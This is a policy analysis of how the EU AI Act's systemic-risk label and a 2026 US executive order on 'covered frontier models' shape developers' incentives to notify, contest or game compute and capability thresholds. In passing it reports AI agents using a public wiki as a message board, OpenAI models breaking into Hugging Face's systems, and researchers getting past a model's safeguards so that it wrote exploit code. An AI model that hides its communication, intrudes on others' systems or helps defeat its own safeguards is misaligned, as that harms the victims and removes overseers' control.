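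Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that its model will cross the threshold, even if training isn't finished. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that developers should estimate their compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission then, giving the figure and the method behind it. Otherwise, they should keep tracking the model's total compute. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

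This step rewards a developer for planning a smaller training run. The developer has to make the estimate, so it can't benefit from staying ignorant. In Matthews and Postlewaite's model, by contrast, sellers could avoid a disclosure duty by not testing.

The duty to notify covers fewer models than the label does. Until the Commission adopts official benchmarks, only the compute thresholds trigger notification under its guidelines. A developer whose model matched the best models with half the threshold compute would have no duty to notify, even though the model met the definition. The label applies only to general-purpose models, so specialised models can also fall outside it. The guidelines exclude, for example, a model trained solely to simulate physical systems. On that reasoning, a model that only designed viruses would not receive the label, however dangerous it was.

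### Arguing against the label

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may submit a rebuttal with its notification. The developer bears the burden of proving that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The Commission looks for arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question.

A developer's most promising argument against the label is that its model isn't among the most advanced. In its guidelines, the Commission tells developers to support this argument with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training isn't finished, and strongly advises them to describe the model's size, data and training methods. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations has a better chance of avoiding the label than one trained with 10^26.

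The rebuttal process rewards low scores. A developer that has put little effort into eliciting its model's capabilities will find a rebuttal easier to write, and before training it may be hard to tell an honest forecast from a convenient one. Two rules limit this advantage. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, so a weak rebuttal doesn't delay them. The Commission can also reverse its decision if it later learns that it relied on substantially incomplete or misleading information.

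A developer can't avoid the label by promising safeguards because, according to the guidelines, a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep managing. This is sensible if the label is meant to describe capability, but it gives developers less reason to improve safeguards early than an "off-ramp" like the one American regulators have proposed for nonbank companies.

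### When the Commission acts first

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A model that reaches at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market, and this is the only one of these procedures in which having more users makes designation more likely.

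The consequences depend on how the model got the label:

| | Above the threshold, developer notifies | Above the threshold, developer stays silent | Below the threshold, Commission designates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the developer |
| Fine for not notifying | No | Yes | No |
| Chance to contest under Article 52 | With the notification | None after designation | After six months, then every six months |

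A developer below the threshold therefore has little reason to come forward, since waiting risks only a designation whose duties start later. A developer above the threshold takes a much greater risk by staying silent, because the duties apply retroactively and it may also be fined.

Article 52 gives a right to reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission designated under its own criteria, and only if they have new reasons. Developers that notified the Commission because of a model's training compute have no such right, even though the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise. A developer that notified in 2025 could have an outdated model in 2027 and no clear procedure for removing the label, though it might have withdrawn the model by then.

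### Duties, fines and the code

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to run evaluations that include adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

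Open-weight developers lose more than other developers when they cross the threshold. If they release a model under a free and open licence and don't charge for it, they are normally exempt from the documentation duties, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. These exemptions end when the model gets the systemic-risk label. The Act still allows the developer to release the model's weights, but the developer has to manage the model's risks without control over the copies people download.

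The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for the hypothetical weak developer it would still be a small fraction of the label's value.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't impose these fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. F, the penalty for hiding, was close to zero during the first year, though a developer still in breach when enforcement began could be fined.

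Since then the Commission has also been able to demand access to models, which should raise p, the chance of exposure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for any access the developer's employees have, including to the weights. Developers may not impose technical limits that materially impede an evaluation. The Commission can also make them switch off logging of its tests, so they can't use the logs to learn what it tested for. It can appoint outside experts after considering any contracts they had with developers in the previous year. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

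Developers can reduce the scrutiny they face by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply. Under the guidelines, signatories receive more trust and possibly lower fines, while companies that don't sign may get more requests for information and access. A developer whose model lacks the label can also commit to the code's systemic-risk measures, so the list of signatories doesn't show which models have the label. Signing offers developers modest protection, but it rewards them more for being open about their safeguards than about their models' capabilities.

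### Who has the label

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no official list appears to exist. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the new complaint and whistleblower tools in some detail but mentions no list. The Commission also does not appear to have announced which developers have notified it or whether any have contested the label. It did publish a list in August 2025, reported in IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), but that list covers signatories of the code and is easy to mistake for the one Article 52 requires.

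Indirect evidence suggests that some developers have accepted the label. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about its AI agents, which had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Article 55 requires such reports only from developers of systemic-risk models. OpenAI therefore probably considers at least one of its models to have the label, though it might have reported voluntarily.

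The AI Office also evidently has some idea of which companies are covered. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. He inferred that the AI Office expects developers to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria.

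Press accounts of the requests differ on the numbers. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) refers to dozens of companies, while Cornelißen counts more than 30. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says more than 30 were asked about copyright. The Commission also sent questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models, but didn't name them or say how many there were. It wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release.

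Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't sent these questions to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some. Companies can therefore avoid some paperwork by talking to the AI Office informally, which gives them an incentive to cooperate. But the fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information applies to answers to a formal request, so informal conversations are closer to the cheap talk of Farrell and Gibbons. The companies with the most capable models are probably the most likely to have these conversations.

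On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The threat gives developers more reason to avoid the label, and the lack of an official list removes most of the prestige that might offset it. A developer can still announce that it has the label, but customers can't check the claim against an official list.

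### What counts as training compute

The guidelines tell developers to count any computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning, toward the threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers who merge several models must add up the compute used to train all of them, so splitting the training across models and then merging them doesn't lower the count.

Developers may leave testing, failed experiments, and research that only taught their staff how to train more efficiently out of a model's compute total. They may also leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a new "student" model learns from a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations, uses it to generate private training data with 10^24 operations, and trains a student on that data with another 8 × 10^24. The developer has to count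 the compute used to generate the data, including any data it discarded, but the student's total is still only 9 × 10^24. The student falls below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model far above the threshold.

This isn't a completely safe way to avoid the label. The guidelines also treat everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and they acknowledge that distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The parent model may also need the label, even if the developer never sells it, because a model counts as being on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service. The treatment of internal models became a more urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *You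 Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that a model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, and warns companies not to assume that such models fall outside the Act.

Developers can use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. A reported 9.9 × 10^24 could therefore be consistent with a true figure of almost 1.3 × 10^25. The guidelines ask for developers' best judgement, so they may not deliberately pick the low end of the range, though it would be difficult to prove that they had.

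A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original has the systemic-risk label, the modified model is presumed to need it as well. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^25. But if the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of the general threshold of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The original developer can thus lower the limit for companies that build on its model by keeping its compute secret.

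### Training just below the threshold

If developers were avoiding the label as banks avoid a higher surcharge, one would expect a cluster of models just under 10^25 operations and a gap just above. The best public evidence, Epoch AI's database of models, isn't precise enough to show whether this pattern exists. Epoch considers even its most confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of about three, and leading developers rarely disclose their compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could appear in the data anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25.

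Some developers of open-weight models publish enough information for a better estimate of training compute. The guidelines' formula for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), then by six, to give a rough figure. The table applies this formula to the main training run of five models. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, it counts only the parameters in use.

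| Model | Released | Parameters in use | Tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 379% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
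| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |

The five models show no apparent sign that developers avoided the threshold. Meta trained models on both sides of it, and DeepSeek and Moonshot could have tripled their compute without reaching it. A shortage of advanced chips in China explains how little compute those two used better than European law does. But five models are far too few to show a pattern. All of them also came out before the duty to notify began in August 2025, although legislators had agreed on the threshold in December 2023.

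The leading developers couldn't stay below the threshold without giving up most of the training they need to compete. Epoch estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, fifty times the threshold. If any developers are stopping just short of it, they are probably behind the leaders and do only modest business in Europe. Nobody appears to have published a good test of this, and the developers hold the records needed for one.

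Newer training methods have made compute a poorer guide to capability. DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. The company put the cost of this step at about $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3. The model's score on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 39 per cent to 80 per cent, roughly level with OpenAI's best released model at the time. The training compute for both DeepSeek models remained at about a third of the threshold. If another company had made the same change to V3, it would have used far less than a third of V3's original compute, so it would not have become responsible for the resulting model.

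OpenAI's models show a similar change at a larger scale. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model, because it had found that additional reinforcement learning brought better returns than a bigger main run. Compute still separates very large models from very small ones, but near the threshold it only weakly indicates which model is more dangerous. The Commission has known about the problem for some time. Its research centre commissioned six expert reports on how to classify models, including one about compute thresholds (European Commission (2025)).

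### How rebuttals worked for online platforms

The AI Act's rebuttal procedure has a close precedent in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the companies that control the most important online platforms, called "gatekeepers", may treat users and competitors. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company must notify the Commission, but it may argue that it is an exception by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments", a phrase the AI Act also uses.

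ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried such a rebuttal in 2023, arguing that its market value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to established companies like Meta. The Commission designated it anyway, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in July 2024. The court accepted that ByteDance's worldwide value showed the financial strength behind TikTok. It also found that TikTok, though perhaps a challenger in 2018, had since grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in Europe, even after competitors launched similar video services. The court had earlier refused ByteDance's request to suspend the designation during the case.

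Other rebuttals succeeded. In February 2024, after five-month investigations, the Commission exempted Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising business. In May it exempted the advertising services of X and TikTok, though a rebuttal by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, failed for another service. In October it exempted X's social network. All seven exempted services had met the numerical thresholds, but the Commission concluded that businesses didn't depend on them enough to reach customers.

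The winning arguments generally presented the service as weak compared with its competitors, which is also the most promising argument under the AI Act. But the Commission could check Bing's position against Google's with figures that neither company controlled alone, whereas a developer's claim that its model is behind the leaders depends much more on tests the developer ran itself.

Meta also changed a service to lose its DMA label. It took steps to stop businesses from selling on Facebook Marketplace, and in April 2025 the Commission removed the designation because the number of business users had fallen below 10,000. The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of the user thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPad operating system in April 2024. The system had eleven times the required number of business users, and its consumer numbers were just below the threshold and rising.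 The AI Act similarly lets the Commission designate models trained with less compute than the threshold.

### Zalando and Amazon

A second platform law, the Digital Services Act, imposes extra duties on "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed how the Commission had counted its users. Zalando sells its own goods and also lets other companies sell through its site, but only the second activity makes it a platform under this law.

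Zalando had about 83.3 million monthly users but claimed that only 30.8 million counted, which would have put it well below the threshold. It reached that figure by multiplying the total by other sellers' share of the value of goods sold, about 37 per cent. But a visitor can look at another seller's shoes without buying them, so a share of sales is a poor estimate of how many people saw the offers. In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission could count all 83.3 million, because Zalando couldn't separate the users who had seen other sellers' offers from those who hadn't.

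The ruling suggests how a dispute over training compute might go. A developer that wants to leave failed experiments or a parent model out of its total would need records that count their compute separately. If it can't produce them, the Commission has a good argument for counting everything. The decision also gives companies a reason to keep detailed records, at least if they expect the details to help them.

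Amazon didn't dispute its user numbers but argued that the 45-million-user criterion was unlawful because online shops don't pose the systemic risks the law was meant to address. The General Court rejected this argument in November 2025, holding that legislators had wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that very large marketplaces might expose many people to illegal goods. While the case was pending, Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish a database of its advertisements, but a higher court reversed the suspension after six months. Both Amazon and Zalando said they would appeal.

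A developer that challenged the threshold of 10^25 operations as a crude measure of danger would probably fail, as Amazon did. It might do better by challenging how the Commission counts those operations, because the detailed counting rules are in guidelines that bind nobody outside the Commission. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act.

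## The American "covered frontier model" designation

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) relies on a classified test to designate covered frontier models. An American developer therefore cannot dispute the designation by arguing about a published threshold or counting rules, as it can with the European label.

### What the order provides

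In section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and a threshold for the label "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models get the label after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.

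The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer can help choose. These partners receive the model before the public does, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a developer that follows the whole sequence could wait well over a month before selling the model widely.

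Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Section 3 does not authorize a mandatory licence or approval before release, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The licensing clause covers only section 3, so it doesn't stop officials from restricting a model under another law, which they did ten days after the order.

Developers that take part may get closer security cooperation with defense and civilian agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They may also face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results, and a federal store of these details could attract attackers. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, so a developer that works with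 those agencies during a review also benefits by getting to know a large customer.

### Declining the programme but not the label

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post by Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objected that the NSA designates models "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He added that developers can decline the program but not the label.

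He is right about models already on sale, because the NSA can obtain those as any customer would. But before release, the agency ordinarily has to get the model from its developer, so a developer that doesn't volunteer it can at least postpone the label. The order also imposes no duties based on the label itself and doesn't require anyone to publish a list of covered models. The label therefore hurts a developer that declines the programme only if customers or officials learn of it and treat it as a warning.

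An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days, and Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, defended the order and called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* instead describes the shorter period as a very small concession in an order that prepares the way for licensing.

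Whether a 30-day review delays a launch depends on what else the developer would be doing that month. The hypothetical strong developer, which earns $10 million a day, would lose a net $150 million from the label if its launch were delayed by 30 days, and $750 million if it were delayed by 90. If the developer needed that month anyway to fix faults and prepare the launch, the review causes no delay, the label is worth $150 million, and the developer comes forward without any threat. It breaks even if the review delays the launch by 15 days.

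Sacks's argument holds if developers can run at least half of the review alongside other work. Removing the delay would not stop the hypothetical developer of a weak model from exaggerating its model's capabilities, since it would also gain $150 million from the designation. But the government runs the test, and a weak model can't easily pass it.

### What happened between June and October

The agencies' threshold wasn't due until 1 August, so none of the events in June was a designation under the order. The government used a different law against one developer and made a request to another.

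| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 widely and Claude Mythos 5 to chosen partners | Company statement |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone | Company statement; unnamed US official |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organizations; OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 | Company statements |
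| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 | Company statement; commerce secretary |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for wide release | Press report |
| 14 July | The White House launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | Public launch |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that partner lists will need government approval | Anonymous sources; White House denial |
| 4 August | The White House shows selected companies its finished framework | Press reports, with anonymous sources on the contents |

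Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defense. The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut them all off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

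The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often.

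Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X that the controls had ended, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

Anthropic wanted its product available again, which gave it a strong incentive to call the finding minor. In the same post, it described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both claims can be true because the two products differ in their safeguards. The claims also suit the two audiences in Farrell and Gibbons's theory, since buyers of security tools want an exceptional model and officials want reassurance that the model on general sale is unexceptional.

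Critics attacked both the decision and its legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes export-control regulations as a strained fit for access to a model. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. The article also said it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility toward Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

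Anthropic's cooperation before the recall may be what discourages other developers most. Government testers had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and this didn't protect the company from a sudden recall. The order gives no assurance that a referral counts in a developer's favour, which a developer would want when deciding whether to refer its next model.

OpenAI took a more cautious route two weeks later. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. It opposed making this the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders, but called it the strongest path to a wide release within weeks.

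Press reports go further than the company did. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, said the government was approving access customer by customer. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* gives Bloomberg's count of 20 partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The limited stage had lasted 12 days. The Center, a left-leaning policy institute, infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI's stated reason would also explain its choice.

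The White House was also publicly pressing companies to join. On 24 June, Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that it had called on Meta to submit models for voluntary review, as OpenAI and Google already did. Such pressure gives a developer a reason to take part even if the review itself is of no value to the developer. By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was calling the order a de facto approval regime. Sacks had also become critical of the limits on access, though not of the 30-day review. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes his warning that restricting the best American models departed from the president's strategy.

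### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. PYMNTS's *Banks Face a Faster Cyber Clock as Gold Eagle Goes Live* (2026) describes Gold Eagle in those terms. The order's paragraph on the clearinghouse does not cover who may use a new model.

Three days after the launch, CNBC's anonymous sources described a larger role for it. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeats their claim that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of their cyber programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Quartz (2026) covered the same report more cautiously, saying the administration was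 moving to take control.

Company statements support part of the sources' account. Anthropic wrote that it restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations after the government approved, and that it was still coordinating with officials about its other partners after the controls ended. OpenAI shared its partners' names. The order invites developers to "collaborate" with the government in selecting partners. The remaining dispute is whether a developer can give a model to a partner the government dislikes, and no public case has tested that.

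An official told CBS News on 3 August that the framework for reviewing models was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, the White House went through the framework with a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

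Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources, mainly in Axios' *Scoop*. According to these sources, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would review the models, keep them in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. The government reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible.

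*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration doesn't appear to have released it since.

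Outsiders also can't easily see whether developers are following it. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned wider access over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This staged release could be the last step of a government review, but companies also stage releases for ordinary technical and commercial reasons.

### Who gains from leaving out open-weight models

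The order covers AI models in general, so the framework introduced the reported exclusion of open-weight models. It probably did so because a 30-day preview and a list of trusted partners serve no purpose for a model that anyone can already download. Lack of NSA access can't be the reason, since the agency can download and test published weights without asking anyone.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports two opposing views of how the exclusion affects competition. Some people expect it to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they will face fewer obstacles. An open-weight developer can publish its model when it is ready, without waiting for a review or negotiating over partners.

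This also gives a developer near the threshold a reason to publish weights it might otherwise have kept private. The hypothetical strong developer wouldn't publish, because the label costs it $150 million, or 15 days' earnings, and free copies of its model would probably cost it far more. A follower with few paying customers would lose much less by publishing. The framework encourages such a company to choose a form of release that nobody can reverse, whereas the EU withdraws its open-source exemptions when a model gets the systemic-risk label.

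Open-weight models can also be powerful. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot launched in mid-July, matched or exceeded Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Officials in Washington worry most about Chinese open-weight models, according to Nolan, but the framework doesn't cover them. Moonshot would have been very unlikely to volunteer for an American review, but the NSA could still have assessed its model and warned the operators of important networks.

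Others argue that the exclusion will hurt open-weight developers by pushing customers toward closed models that look "government-approved". PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies could treat the government's review as a seal of inspection. An open-weight developer couldn't earn that seal, however safe its model was. The exclusion would spare the developer the burdens of designation, but it could lose banks whose compliance staff insisted on the seal.

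A developer's customers probably determine which effect matters more. A developer whose users are researchers and small start-ups loses little, while one that hopes to sell support to banks could lose a lot. There is no good sales evidence yet. The seal is also worth less while the framework is secret, because a bank can't know what the review proves without knowing what the government tested for.

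Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. The government could let them submit models voluntarily before publishing the weights. This would address the complaint about lost customers without creating an obstacle for developers that prefer not to participate.

Closed-model developers a little behind the leaders are in a similar position. Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. A company that is left out avoids the review but can't use the label to impress investors.

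### What a secret threshold does

A secret threshold prevents developers from aiming just below it, but they can still have a reason to make their models score lower. Suppose the NSA's test gives scores from 0 to 100 and designation costs a developer $150 million. If everyone knows that the threshold is 60, a developer whose model would score 61 saves the full $150 million by scoring two points lower. If developers know only that the threshold is between 50 and 70, with every value equally likely, each point hidden by a developer whose model scores in that range lowers its chance of designation by 5 percentage points and saves it $7.5 million on average.

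No single point is worth $150 million any more, but every developer scoring between 50 and 70 now has some reason to lower its score. Whether secrecy helps depends on how much that costs. If lowering the score by a point costs $10 million in extra work or lost sales, developers stop gaming it. If it costs $1 million, gaming spreads from the few developers just above a known cutoff to all those in the range.

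Some developers may be able to estimate the secret threshold by asking about several models, since they learn something from each answer. If the models' scores happen to fall in the right places, three answers could narrow the 20-point range to 2.5 points. Large companies have more models to ask about than a start-up, which may have only one. OpenAI, for example, announced three sizes of GPT-5.6 on the same day. The large companies also attended the August briefing.

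There is a reasonable case for classifying the test questions, since developers could train their models on published hacking tasks and foreign governments could learn which weaknesses the NSA considers important. These risks don't justify hiding what kind of ability the test measures or roughly how much of it leads to designation, because both could be published without revealing the questions.

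The order hinders honest self-assessment more than it hinders gaming. The simple model of self-referral assumes that a developer knows whether its AI model qualifies for designation. Under the order, the developer has to ask the government, and asking reveals information about the model before the developer knows whether it needed to. A company that expects the designation to hurt it has little reason to ask. Most staff at AI companies also lack security clearances, as *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes, so the people who run a developer's own tests may never learn which results matter.

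A secret threshold also makes concealment hard to punish. The order contains no penalty for staying silent, so F is zero unless officials retaliate by other means. If Congress added a penalty, a developer could plausibly argue that it could not have known its model was above the threshold. Publishing even an approximate threshold would remove that excuse.

Finally, a developer would struggle to appeal its designation. MetLife defeated its designation because the council had published guidance and then failed to follow it. A developer that disputes the NSA's label would have no such document to cite, and the order gives it no procedure for contesting the decision. It might sue under another law, but it would have to show a court that the label had caused harm despite imposing no duties. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this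 process with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts or outside experts can eventually review. Secrecy also protects errors in the developer's favour, because nobody outside the government can challenge a decision that a dangerous model falls below the threshold.

### A month without the model

One of the framework's reported terms could make referral much more burdensome for developers. Axios's sources said that during the 30-day review "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's own staff would lose some or all use of the model. The wording could also refer to government employees, in which case it is an ordinary security rule and places no burden on the developer.

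If it does apply to the developer's staff, the cost could be large, because AI companies use their newest models to write code and do research. If this use is worth $5 million a day to the invented strong developer, losing it for 30 days costs $150 million, and the label's value falls from −$150 million to −$300 million. At a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty needed to make honesty cheaper than dishonesty doubles from $750 million to $1.5 billion.

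The loss occurs even when the review doesn't delay the launch, which weakens Sacks's defense of the 30 days. The label was worth $150 million to this developer when the review fit entirely into launch preparations, but it is worth nothing if the developer also can't use its model during that month. The developer then has no reason of its own to come forward. Asking for models that are almost ready for release makes the problem worse, because those are the most useful to the staff.

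A developer could reduce its loss by using the model internally for as long as possible before referring it, so the government would see it only after months of use. The order ties government access to a planned release to trusted partners, so the government might never see a model that the developer doesn't release. This gap matters because a model used only internally can still do harm, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed.

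Limits on staff access reduce the chance that an insider steals the model or that it causes harm inside the company before testing is finished. But the government could get much of that protection by letting staff keep working with the model under the same detailed logging it reportedly requires of reviewers, which would make referral less burdensome for developers.

### Proposals for change

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These nonprofit institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure buildings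 and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on funding from the developers whose models they would test. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

This would be a check on a developer's claims and probably on honest mistakes by the NSA, but a weaker one on political pressure, because the centres depend on government contracts. The Federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable. Even an extra week would be noticeable in a 30-day review.

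Its other proposal is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does, so that a hospital network or a software company could tell whether it qualified. As an extreme example, the Center for American Progress says that without criteria, an administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party's. Published criteria would also let developers choose partners without guessing whom officials would accept. Neither proposal would reveal the threshold for designation, so developers would still have to ask whether their models met it.

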